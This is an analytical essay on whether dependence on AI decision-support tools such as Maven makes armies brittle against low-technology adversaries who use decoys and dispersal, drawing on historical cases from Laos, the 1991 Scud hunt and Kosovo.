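# Brittleness of AI-dependent militaries against low-technology adversaries

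## What AI decision support is, and why dependence on it might make an army fragile

An AI decision support system is software that turns military data into detections, rankings, recommendations or plans and leaves the decision to a human. Armed forces have used decision support software since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the early versions ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Current ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and between them they can process drone video, radar returns, intercepted calls and written reports. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the system's users had doubled since January, from about 50,000.

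Armies with such systems often face low-technology adversaries, which rely mainly on cheap, simple or improvised means such as decoys, tunnels, couriers and mines, even if they also own advanced weapons. Well-equipped armies struggled against such opponents long before command posts used AI. They pursued information dominance, the ability to know much more about the battlefield than the enemy and act on that knowledge, but this did not reliably win their wars. AI might lead to the same problem or help solve it.

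Brittleness and dependence are different problems. A system is brittle if it performs well under expected conditions but fails sharply when conditions change or an enemy interferes. A force is dependent on a system if it cannot do the task acceptably when the system is unavailable or wrong. A brittle tool therefore does little harm if the army can work without it, and even a robust tool can leave a dependent army helpless if the network goes down.

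### One target through the kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Suppose an army that uses Maven is looking for a truck-mounted rocket launcher parked beside a farm building.

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to troops in the field. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. The project's flagship software is the Maven Smart System. The fullest public description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes Aalok Mehta, who directs the institute's AI center, as calling the system "essentially an overlay" of sensor data, satellite imagery and reports of troop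 positions.

A drone films the farm. Computer-vision models, which label objects in images, scan the video and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Analysts need this help because drones and satellites collect more imagery than they can review. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded footage that nobody watched, and an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

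A box on a screen is weak evidence, so the analyst compares it with other sources, such as a radar image or an intercepted call. Before Maven, these sources were in separate systems with incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts. Maven puts them on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

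Analysts must now weigh the launcher against other possible targets. Wood and colleagues treat nominating targets as a separate use of decision support, with difficulties that intelligence processing does not share. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can help here. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said that they can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help an analyst interpret what the enemy intends. This is a much longer inferential step than the earlier ones, because it goes from identifying a launcher in an image to judging whether its crew plans to fire tonight.

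Once an officer selects the launcher, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one and orders the strike from the same screen. The staff then uses sensor feeds to estimate what the strike destroyed, a step called battle damage assessment. This step relies on the same kinds of sensors as the original detection, so a decoy that looked real on camera before the strike may also leave convincing wreckage.

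The gains in speed are large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An unnamed official at the agency that runs Maven's imagery models credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigor. These figures do not establish that rigor is preserved, because they measure speed and staffing but not how many of the labels were right. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

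### Software that drafts the plan

Language models can also help with larger decisions than whether to strike one launcher. They can draft courses of action, the alternative plans that staffs prepare for a commander to choose from. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early planning aid from the US Army's research laboratory. The user gives a language model the mission, the terrain, a list of forces and extracts from military doctrine. The model proposes several plans, each with an order for every friendly unit. The commander picks one, asks for changes in plain English, and approves the result.

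Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with game pieces representing tanks, infantry and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the defenders and seize an objective. The score rose ten points for each crossing and each enemy loss, and fell ten for each retreat and each friendly loss. COA-GPT produced plans in seconds, and over 50 simulated battles its text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, one of which had needed 112,000 practice battles. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below a human expert. COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did, possibly because it gave one set of orders at the start while the other methods kept adjusting theirs.

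For an army hunting a hidden launcher, the test's set-up matters more than the score. The enemy ground forces moved by script to fixed defensive positions, and their one air unit flew a fixed patrol. COA-GPT also received the type and coordinates of every enemy unit on the map, which a low-technology adversary works to hide. Later designs address part of this problem. The planner in *IFPV* (2026) tests its drafts against a simulated opponent, and it raised mission success by 19.4% over a language model that plans in a single step, though the opponent is still a model that the designers built.

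In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI planning tools with serving officers in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, because of subtle faults like a sensor that did not suit the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

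The machines did far better in the third experiment. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% for humans, who needed around 19 minutes. This result counts against assuming that human plans are safer. But the simulation could not fully represent weather, which staff introduced by hand as airfield closures and delays, so the 97% is weak evidence about the kind of mistake seen in the previous experiment.

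*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier stage of planning, in which the staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Twenty language models received the documents for ten invented crises, and their briefs were graded against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62% of them. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58% when a document stated the answer and 33% when the model had to infer it. Six in ten failures were omissions. The study had no human briefs for comparison, so it doesn't show whether officers would have done better. But omissions are hard for a supervising officer to catch, because every line in the brief may be true even when something important is missing.

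### Schneider's paradox

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider wrote *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016) for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute. She explained how the same technology can make a force both stronger and easier to break, and sorted armed forces by how much of their fighting relies on digital networks.

A digitally independent force uses radio, fixed cable and line-of-sight weapons. It coordinates badly over distance and reacts slowly, but it has little worth hacking. Schneider's examples were Cuba and Zimbabwe, which were independent more from lack of money or need than by choice. A digitally enabled force uses networks to fight better but can carry on without them. For instance, its radar station receives target data over a link and searches with its own equipment if the link fails. A digitally dependent force builds its campaigns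 around the network and has not kept the means to fight without it. In 2016 Schneider thought few states, if any, were fully dependent, though the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving in that direction.

Her grid of the possible combinations leaves one cell empty, the one every defense ministry would like to occupy:

| | High vulnerability | Low vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | Digitally dependent: most capable, most prone to inadvertent conflict | Not possible with the technology of the time |
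| Medium capability | Digitally enabled | Digitally enabled: most stable, the best case |
| Low capability | Digitally incompetent | Digitally independent: least likely to win, least prone to inadvertent conflict |

The same connections that make a military more capable also make it more vulnerable. Schneider's example of this paradox is the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. Its makers advertised a 50% chance of a kill with the old analog radar and 72 to 99% with a digital upgrade, which tracks more targets, takes data from headquarters and handles jamming automatically. But the upgrade also adds a network, software and hardware from outside suppliers, all of which an enemy can attack. And because the digital radar interprets signals for its crew, the crew may lose the skill to recognize when the radar is being deceived and override it.

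Schneider compared digital technology with railways and the combustion engine because it is part of every weapon and every level of command, so a single weakness can spread widely. Engines made armies powerful but dependent on oil, and the American oil embargo weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. She argued that digital dependence likewise gives both sides in a crisis a reason to strike first. She recommended that militaries use digital technology without becoming dependent on it, by keeping manual modes, training crews to work off the network and planning campaigns that do not require it. She acknowledged that old equipment is expensive to keep and that manual drills take time away from practice with the better system.

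Schneider had hacking and missile strikes on data centers in mind, and many low-technology adversaries can do neither. AI gives them more opportunity to interfere, because a plywood decoy of a launcher can feed false information into the system through the drone's own camera, without any hacking. The lost-skill problem also applies to AI and is probably worse, since Maven interprets far more for its users than a radar display does.

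It is uncertain where Maven's users stand on Schneider's scale. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" others. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026. This kind of consolidation is how an enabled force drifts into dependence, but showing whether Maven's users have become dependent would require a targeting cell of 20 to switch the software off and try to do the work without it.

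### Decision advantage and the price of cheap prediction

Commanders and officials argue that these systems give them decision advantage, the ability to understand and decide faster and better than the enemy. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, gave that as his reason for making Maven a permanent program in March 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the result "magic on the battlefield" at the conference Harper covered.

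Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the DASH experiments, made the case more carefully. A bomber can approach its target by many routes, each with its own dangers and needs for refueling, intelligence and protection. Software can lay out many of these combinations at once. Commanders carry out a few and keep the others open as the situation develops. On this view, AI makes a force less brittle because commanders can have another plan in less than a minute when the enemy does something unexpected. Officers who received the software's output were more measured. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who came to the third experiment as a sceptic, rated some of it as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

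The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubt that faster answers are enough. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which covers recognizing a launcher in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgment means deciding what matters and what each outcome is worth. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment used with it, much as a lower price for bread raises the demand for butter. Both tend to be lacking in war, a point their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) develops at length.

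How much AI helps therefore depends on the task. Machines can take over where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics and administration. People and machines have to work together on intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but the judgments are hard. Strategy and command remain human work because the data are poor and the judgments are hard. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with sparse or unreliable data, since the machine will keep working toward the goal even when the data are bad. Goldfarb and Lindsay give targeting error as an example. An opponent who hides launchers and builds dummies makes the other side's targeting data sparser and less reliable.

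Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to do this deliberately. If an AI-equipped army's strength comes from data and judgment, both become worth attacking, and an enemy who cannot beat the software at its own problem will "change the problem." It can adopt tactics that are absent from the training data, plant false data, place its forces where any strike will be morally fraught, or try to weaken the public's and allies' willingness to keep fighting. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think long, indecisive and controversial wars are at least as plausible as the faster wars and accidental escalation commonly expected from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a National Interest article on the early fighting in Ukraine, they observed that AI was helping the defender to hold out, and so to prolong the war.

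The two camps agree on a good deal. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machine learning can help a staff that has more sensor data than it can handle, and Ohlund leaves the final decision to people. They disagree about what happens after the enemy has had time to adapt, and neither COA-GPT's scripted defenders nor the DASH scores for viable plans can settle that. One weakness in Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is that they wrote when machine learning mostly classified and forecast. Language models now draft briefs and plans, so some of what they counted as judgment may be becoming easier to automate too. The MA-Bench results suggest that judgment was still the weakest part of the machines' work in October 2026.

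### Three claims and four kinds of failure

The case against heavy reliance on AI decision support comes down to three claims, and they can be true or false separately.

The fragility claim is that a force relying on these systems does much worse once an enemy deceives the systems or cuts them off. A defeat supports this claim only if the force did worse than it would have without the system, or had nothing else to fall back on. The overconfidence claim is that commanders trust the system's output more than it deserves. Psychologists have documented both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject that output even when it is the better guide, so this claim needs evidence from soldiers. The escalation claim is that AI advice, or the speed it allows, widens or worsens a conflict when the side responsible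 did not intend it.

When a force with superior information fails, what broke also matters because the remedies differ. The example of the launcher beside the farm can illustrate all four possibilities.

The enemy may have deceived the sensors, for example by building a plywood launcher or hiding the real one in a tunnel. More sensors of different types may help, and so may sending a patrol to look up close.

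The sensors may have worked even though the model's inference was wrong. The truck is real, but the tubes on it are irrigation pipe, which the model misidentified because it learned from images of a country where farmers don't use such pipe. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Another camera would give the model a sharper picture of the pipe but wouldn't correct the error.

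An army may lose AI decision support because its communications links fail or a supplier is no longer available. Jamming and cut cables are familiar causes, and commercial AI has added others. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over limits on Claude's use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch. NATO's version of Maven supports models from several companies, including Mistral and Meta, according to the defense publisher Janes. A supplier's safeguards can also interrupt the work. In the MA-Bench tests, a content filter stopped Claude Fable 5.1 partway through every brief for one crisis and four of the five briefs for another.

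Finally, the force may destroy its targets without achieving its war aim. It may hit hundreds of real launchers, and the enemy may still fight on. Goldfarb and Lindsay's comment on Ukraine fits this case: "fancy tactics are no substitute for bad strategy." Armies failed in this way before they had AI, so such a failure counts against AI only where commanders believed they were winning partly because of the software or the long list of targets it made possible.

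## Sensors against trucks, missile launchers and tanks, 1967 to 1999

The United States first used sensors and computers on a large scale to hunt a hidden enemy in the jungle of southern Laos. North Vietnam supplied its war in the South through this region along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads, footpaths and waterways. By 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara no longer believed that bombing North Vietnam would stop the traffic. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) recounts how he turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists, who studied the problem that summer and proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors. McNamara went ahead with the plan over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The military finished only the electronic part in Laos, code-named Igloo White, which began operating in late 1967.

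Igloo White did the job of a modern decision support system without machine learning. Its computers turned raw signals into detections and forecasts, and officers decided where to send the aircraft.

### From a tremor to an air strike

Planes dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. The most common type was a 25-pound spike that buried itself in the ground and detected vibrations from passing trucks and people. Acoustic sensors, which picked up engines and voices, hung from the treetops by their parachutes or stuck in the ground with an antenna that looked like a weed. Later models saved their batteries by not transmitting until a technician switched them on. The cheapest type cost $619 in 1972, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign.

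The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the ground station at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, so aircraft circled near the trail around the clock to relay them. At the base, a unit of about 400 people called Task Force Alpha ran two IBM computers, which stored the position of every sensor and a map of the known roads. As the sensors in a string went off one after another, the computers calculated a convoy's direction and speed and predicted where it would be some minutes later. Analysts had to weed out false alarms from wind, thunder and animals, especially frogs. They also had to know the terrain, because an acoustic sensor picked up sounds from every direction at distances of up to a kilometer.

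In bad weather, Task Force Alpha directed some of the bombing itself. The computer estimated when the trucks would pass a chosen point on the road, and fighter crews waiting nearby then bombed that point, often from 15,000 feet and through cloud. A once-secret U.S. Air Force study (2020) of the 1970–71 dry season counted 2,586 such strikes on moving trucks between October and April. Crews reported 338 trucks destroyed, but weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of the strikes. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations at the Seventh Air Force in Saigon, later doubted that anyone could prove this method had destroyed a single truck.

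At first, in the 1969–70 dry season, Task Force Alpha detected far more traffic than anyone could attack. Reports of every convoy would have swamped the airborne command post that controlled the strikes, so the analysts passed on only about 4 percent of the truck movements they processed. About one in eight of those, or one in 200 of all detected movements, reached a strike aircraft or a forward air controller, a pilot who finds targets for others.

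The following season, the Air Force let Task Force Alpha radio the pilots directly. By March and April 1971, it was passing on about 30 percent of the movements, and crews credited these tips with 1,885 destroyed trucks. Trucks reported destroyed or damaged because of the tips made up a fifth of all the trucks the crews claimed in those months. Better links clearly got more information to the pilots, but it is less clear whether they led to more destroyed trucks, because nobody knew how many the same crews would have found by themselves. The most successful aircraft against trucks was the AC-130 gunship, a transport plane with side-firing cannon, and its crews found most of their targets with the plane's own night sensors.

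The surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion. Laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft brought the total to slightly over $2 billion. Nalty puts running costs at about $200 million a year in one chapter, which would be about $1 billion over five years, but at least $2 billion overall in another.

### Counting the trucks

The Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. The claims for 1970–71 alone exceeded the number of trucks that American officials thought North Vietnam owned.

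Part of the explanation was a counting rule. That season, AC-130 crews recorded a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimeter shell hit it and as damaged if a shell landed just short, whether or not anything burned. Near the end of the season, the Air Force had gunships fire at ordinary American trucks at Bien Hoa, a base in South Vietnam. Near misses did little more than flatten tires, and some direct hits caused damage a mechanic could easily repair. From then on, a truck had to explode or burn to count as destroyed. Under the new rule, the gunships' total for the season would have been 4,595 instead of 10,112.

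During the 1969–70 season, aircrews claimed 4,747 trucks in cases where they also asked for photographs. Reconnaissance jets got good pictures of most of the sites, but the pictures confirmed only 171 kills. The commander of the reconnaissance wing allowed for wrong coordinates and for wrecks that the North Vietnamese had dragged under the trees, and still thought the number should have been much higher. Wrong coordinates could have hidden many kills, because the standard maps of southern Laos contained errors of several thousand meters, so 171 is a minimum rather than an estimate of the real number.

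The sensors gave a third way to check the crews' claims. Analysts subtracted the trucks that went home from those that entered Laos and found a net inflow of about 4,500 in 1970–71. They added 1,500 for traffic the sensors had missed and for trucks already in Laos, which brought the total to about 6,000. Crews said they had destroyed 16,226 trucks, far more than that total, and damaged another 4,700. The year before, headquarters in the Pacific had raised a similar mismatch, and the Seventh Air Force had replied that the sensors missed a large part of the traffic. The Air Force study noted that if the sensors could not measure how many trucks entered Laos, they could not measure how many left it for the battlefields either, a figure the Air Force was using to show that the campaign worked.

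Intelligence agencies in Washington counted only 75 percent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 percent of those reported damaged, to allow for repairs and pilots' mistakes, according to the CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972). Air & Space Forces Magazine mistakenly says that the formula threw out 75 percent of the claims. Even after this discount, estimated losses for 1965 to 1971 came to nearly 48,000 trucks, which the CIA thought might be too high. North Vietnam had imported about 36,400 trucks in those years, while its fleet had grown from between 10,000 and 12,000 to between 18,000 and 23,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, it could have lost only about 27,000 trucks from all causes, unless it imported more than the CIA knew about.

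The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later argued that the Air Force's claims of trucks destroyed in Laos were at least a reasonable starting point, because he found that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. But if losses had equaled imports, the fleet would have stayed the same size, and by the CIA's figures it nearly doubled.

### Countermeasures, documented and doubtful

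The best-documented countermeasures were simple. The North Vietnamese built trellises over the roads and covered them with vines, fresh branches and potted plants. By January 1973, a truck could drive the whole trail under cover except at river crossings. They also set up dummy truck parks with wooden and canvas vehicles, visible from the air but not suspiciously obvious. They put cans of fuel inside wrecked trucks so that a hit produced a convincing fire. The Air Force's stricter counting rule was little help against this trick because it required a burning truck. The fuel cans probably had a limited effect, though, since most attacks were on moving trucks.

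In the 1971–72 season, truck drivers learned to set off in the late afternoon, when the daytime fighter-bombers had left but it was still too light for the gunships. American commanders in Saigon suspected that supplies were also moving down the rivers and then by oxcart and bicycle, which the sensors on the truck roads would not detect.

There is less evidence that the North Vietnamese fooled the sensors themselves. One of their generals, Dinh Duc Thieu, said troops could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the plane dived at a shallower angle and the object fell more slowly. They could then find the sensor and destroy it, or avoid it. Nalty thinks they may also have played recordings of truck noise to some sensors. Soldiers certainly found some sensors. On a tape that the Air Force played for a Senate committee, a work party chops down a tree to reach one, and the tree falls on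 them. Two more famous stories are that the North Vietnamese herded animals along the trail and that they confused chemical sensors with buckets of urine hung from trees. Air & Space Forces Magazine repeats both without giving a source.

### The tanks that the sensors missed

Seventh Air Force analysts estimated that only about 12 percent of the supplies entering Laos in 1970–71 made it through. This estimate came almost entirely from sensors on roads the Americans already knew about. In February 1971, South Vietnamese troops crossed into Laos in Operation Lam Son 719 and found more roads than aerial photographs had shown. Intelligence agencies also disagreed about how much was getting through. CIA's *Laotian Logistics and the Intelligence Community* records that officials had to prepare this dispute for a White House meeting, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency held that the flow was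 well below the previous year's.

On March 30, 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, some of which had come down the trail undetected. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Air Force in the Pacific, asked his staff how they had missed so much. His analyst C. V. Sturdevant answered that the sensors had covered only the known roads that trucks could use, and that the estimates had treated these roads as the whole network. The sensors had mostly worked, but the analysts took the lack of signals to mean that little was moving, even though much of the trail had no sensors. This is good evidence for the overconfidence claim, because the estimates looked precise and senior officers relied on them.

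A smaller project that spring was brittle in the strict sense. Technicians modified microphones to respond only to the hum of the diesel generators that powered missile radars. In tests in Florida, the microphones could locate a generator to within twelve yards. In Laos, pilots flying over defended jungle could not place them accurately, and the loudness of a generator depended on which way its exhaust pointed. No one could tell whether a silent microphone was working or broken. One air strike based on the system hit a microphone instead of the generator.

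American assessments at the time differed on how much the whole campaign hurt North Vietnam. A study for the Defense Department concluded that the bombing in Laos did not limit the level of enemy activity, partly because 85 percent of enemy supplies had come from sources the bombing did not affect. The Joint Chiefs asked why, in that case, Hanoi kept expanding the trail. After the 1970–71 season, they judged that North Vietnam could continue a drawn-out war almost indefinitely but could not sustain large offensives in Cambodia and northern South Vietnam at the same time. Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime operations analyst, later argued that the flow of supplies fell sharply after 1970, and that Hanoi may have invaded because its stocks in the South were running down. The Air Force lost less than a third as many aircraft in the campaign as in the earlier bombing of North Vietnam.

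Gilster and Nalty both trace the failure to a problem that even a perfect count of trucks would not have solved. North Vietnam chose when to fight, so it could wait whenever supplies ran short and get by on the little that arrived. Attacks on supply lines do more damage when ground fighting forces the enemy to use up its supplies, but American ground troops were withdrawing for most of this period.

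### The hunt for Scuds

In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft had much better sensors and flew over open desert, but had just as much trouble finding vehicles. Iraq used mobile launchers to fire Scuds, inaccurate Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, had called them "militarily insignificant," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. But they mattered politically, because an Israeli counterattack might have driven the Arab states out of the coalition. Four days into the air campaign, commanders turned their attention to the mobile launchers.

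SOF News' *Desert Storm*, an account of the special forces' part in the hunt for Iraqi missile launchers, describes crews hiding the launchers under camouflage, moving them at night and driving off quickly after each launch, while decoy vehicles elsewhere drew the coalition's aircraft. But a critic quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* argued that the Air Force had failed to find a handful of launchers that the Iraqis had not masked at all.

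Aircrews in the Gulf War reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. The most careful assessment of these reports came from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the Air Force commissioned after the war. The Department of Defense's *VII. Scud Oxidizer Incidents* cites the Survey's finding that most of the targets, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like launchers to the sensors.

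The Survey also found that the weak step in the kill chain was picking out the launcher. Its summary report by Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen, which PBS reproduces in part, counted 42 occasions when the crews of strike aircraft already in the air saw a Scud launch. They found the target well enough to attack it on only eight of those occasions. They failed on the others because their sensors could not pick out one truck from that height and distance at night, even after the launch had narrowed the search to a small area. A faster network would not have solved this problem, since the crews had seen the flame themselves and did not have to wait for a report from a distant headquarters. American pilots hunting Iranian launchers in 2026 had to find the same kind of target.

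The hunt may still have been worth the effort. The Survey found that Iraq's rate of fire fell from about five missiles a day in the first ten days to little more than one a day afterward, with a rise near the end. Crews who must keep hiding have less time to fire, though it is hard to separate this effect from Iraq's own decisions about how many missiles to save. The main purpose of the hunt was to keep Israel out of the war, and Israel did stay out.

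### Biddle on skill and technology

The rest of the Gulf War went so well for the coalition that many officers and analysts saw it as the start of a new era. The coalition's ground attack lasted 100 hours, and Iraqi fire killed fewer than one in 3,000 of its troops. The usual explanation was that the Iraqis could not match the coalition's technology, which included night sights, precision weapons and surveillance.

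The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed this in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He pointed out that hundreds of Iraqi armored vehicles survived the bombing and fought back, so the air campaign alone could not explain why so few of the attackers died. The best American tanks could not explain it either, because Marine units in older vehicles also had very low losses. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, fought in several battles, which did not fit another common explanation, that the Iraqis would not fight.

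Biddle argued that new technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. The Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The loose sand did not stop American shells, and the piles showed gunners where to aim. Iraqi units often failed to post lookouts far enough forward, so they had little warning. Their gunnery was also poor. With thermal sights, which detect heat, American crews could see through darkness and blowing sand and hit Iraqi tanks from too far away to be seen themselves. They were also skilled enough to exploit the Iraqis' mistakes.

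Biddle tested how technology and Iraqi mistakes affected American losses by using computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting. In that battle, on February 26, 1991, an American cavalry regiment destroyed a Republican Guard brigade. The military had reconstructed it in unusual detail, so analysts could change one condition at a time and run it again. Simulated American losses rose when the Americans lost their technical advantages, but they also rose sharply when the Americans kept those advantages and the Iraqis prepared their positions properly. Biddle concluded that mistakes lead to heavier losses against advanced weapons than against older ones, and that an enemy who makes few mistakes can take away much of the advantage those weapons give.

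One battle is a narrow basis for a theory of war, and a simulation cannot easily reproduce the effect of weeks of bombing on the defenders' morale. Biddle's argument is also reassuring for low-technology armies only if they have the training and discipline to dig in, spread out and stay hidden. Better sensors leave an army without these skills worse off, and AI that finds poorly hidden tanks faster is a real gain for the attacker. On Biddle's account, the risk is that an army that beats a careless opponent will expect the same result against a careful one.

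### Decoys and dispersal in Kosovo

NATO met a more careful opponent eight years later. On March 24, 1999, it began bombing Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of small missiles and guns. Because NATO fought without ground troops, the Serbian army did not have to mass against an invasion, so it scattered its vehicles among villages, woods and barns. It built dummy tanks and made fake artillery from logs and old truck wheels. It also stretched plastic sheeting across one river to imitate a bridge, and NATO pilots bombed it repeatedly.

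On the war's fourth night, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117, an American stealth aircraft designed to be nearly invisible to radar. The battery used an older, analog version of the SA-3, the 1960s anti-aircraft missile that Schneider used to illustrate her paradox of digital upgrades. Its commander, Zoltán Dani, later said that his crew found the aircraft's rough position with an old long-wave radar, against which stealth works less well, and switched on the missile's guidance radar for only seconds at a time so that NATO could not find and attack it. The battery also moved often.

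NATO's mistakes helped him. Benjamin Lambeth of RAND, a research organization that works for the US military, reported in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001) that the F-117s had been reusing the same routes, that intelligence had lost track of the battery, and that the jamming aircraft were too far away to protect the plane properly. The loss was as much a failure of planning and intelligence as of stealth. Such losses were also rare. Serbian crews fired hundreds of missiles in 78 days but brought down only two piloted aircraft.

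The dispute over tanks repeated the one over trucks in Laos. At the end of the war, the Pentagon claimed about 120 destroyed tanks. That summer, investigators visited the sites of reported strikes, and a NATO team under Brigadier General John Corley compared what they found with pilots' reports, cockpit video and other intelligence. In September, General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, announced the results:

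| Pilots' reports of strikes on tanks | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports | 181 |
| Successful, according to NATO | 93 |
| Hits on decoys | 9 |
| Repeat hits on the same tank | 19 |
| Too little evidence to judge | 60 |

Investigators had found only 26 of the 93 as wrecks on the ground, and those 26 included self-propelled artillery. *Newsweek*'s *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000) then published figures from an unreleased Air Force report. According to the report, the bombing had destroyed 14 tanks, and investigators could find evidence for only 58 of NATO's 744 confirmed strikes on vehicles and guns.

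Clark and Corley denied any cover-up. They replied that a search for wrecks weeks after a strike will always undercount, because the Serbs had time to tow away damaged vehicles and good reason to do so. NATO had counted the other 67 tanks only where at least two kinds of evidence agreed. The objection is fair, as it was in Laos, but 93 is still uncertain, because a video of an explosion and an informant's report can agree and both be wrong about what exploded. The evidence supports a figure anywhere from about a dozen tanks to about 90. Even at the highest figure, most of the Serbian tanks in Kosovo were still in working order, and reporters watched long columns of them drive home in June.

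Decoys explain little of the gap between claimed and confirmed tank hits. By NATO's count, pilots hit nine dummy tanks, while another 60 claims lacked evidence. Hiding and dispersal probably did more to save the Yugoslav army, although a dummy that costs almost nothing can be worth building even if it rarely works.

Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, nevertheless accepted NATO's terms on June 3 and withdrew his forces from Kosovo. Stephen Hosmer's 2001 RAND study of the decision concluded that Milošević feared much heavier bombing of Serbia's cities and economy if he refused. Russia had also stopped backing him, and a ground invasion had begun to look possible. The army's success at hiding did not protect power stations and bridges, which cannot move, but it let Serbian forces keep expelling people for most of the war. More than 800,000 Albanians fled or were driven out of Kosovo. NATO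 won without stopping the units doing the expelling, the task for which it most needed good targeting data.

### Network-centric warfare

In October 1969, with Igloo White in full operation, General William Westmoreland predicted that data links and computers would soon locate and track enemy forces almost instantly. His prediction became doctrine in the 1990s, when the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Vision 2010* (1996) based its plans for future forces on "information superiority," roughly what this field now calls information dominance. Two years later, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka's article *Network-Centric Warfare* gave the doctrine its best-known form.

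Cebrowski and Garstka argued that a force's power would come less and less from its individual ships and aircraft and more from the connections among them. One network would carry data from every sensor, and another would link the weapons, so that a ship could fire at something only a distant aircraft had seen. They borrowed Metcalfe's law, a computer industry rule of thumb that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of its members. They thought that units seeing the same picture could coordinate without waiting for orders, and that a force moving this quickly could close off the enemy's options one after another until his plans collapsed. They took many of their examples from business, including Walmart's use of sales data to manage its stock.

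Supporters of the doctrine could point to successes. In the Gulf War, a well-connected force had defeated a poorly connected one. In Kosovo, a spy plane could send its images to analysts in California, who sent coordinates back to aircraft over the battlefield. Igloo White is also evidence for the value of connecting forces, since a direct radio link to the pilots meant that many more of its detections were used.

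A network can pass on accurate information only if its sensors have picked it up and people have understood it correctly. More links would not have helped the crews who saw a Scud launch but could not find the launcher, or the analysts who had no sensors on the roads North Vietnamese tanks were using. Metcalfe's law assumes that each new connection adds something useful, but a network also shows a convincing decoy to all its users at the same time.

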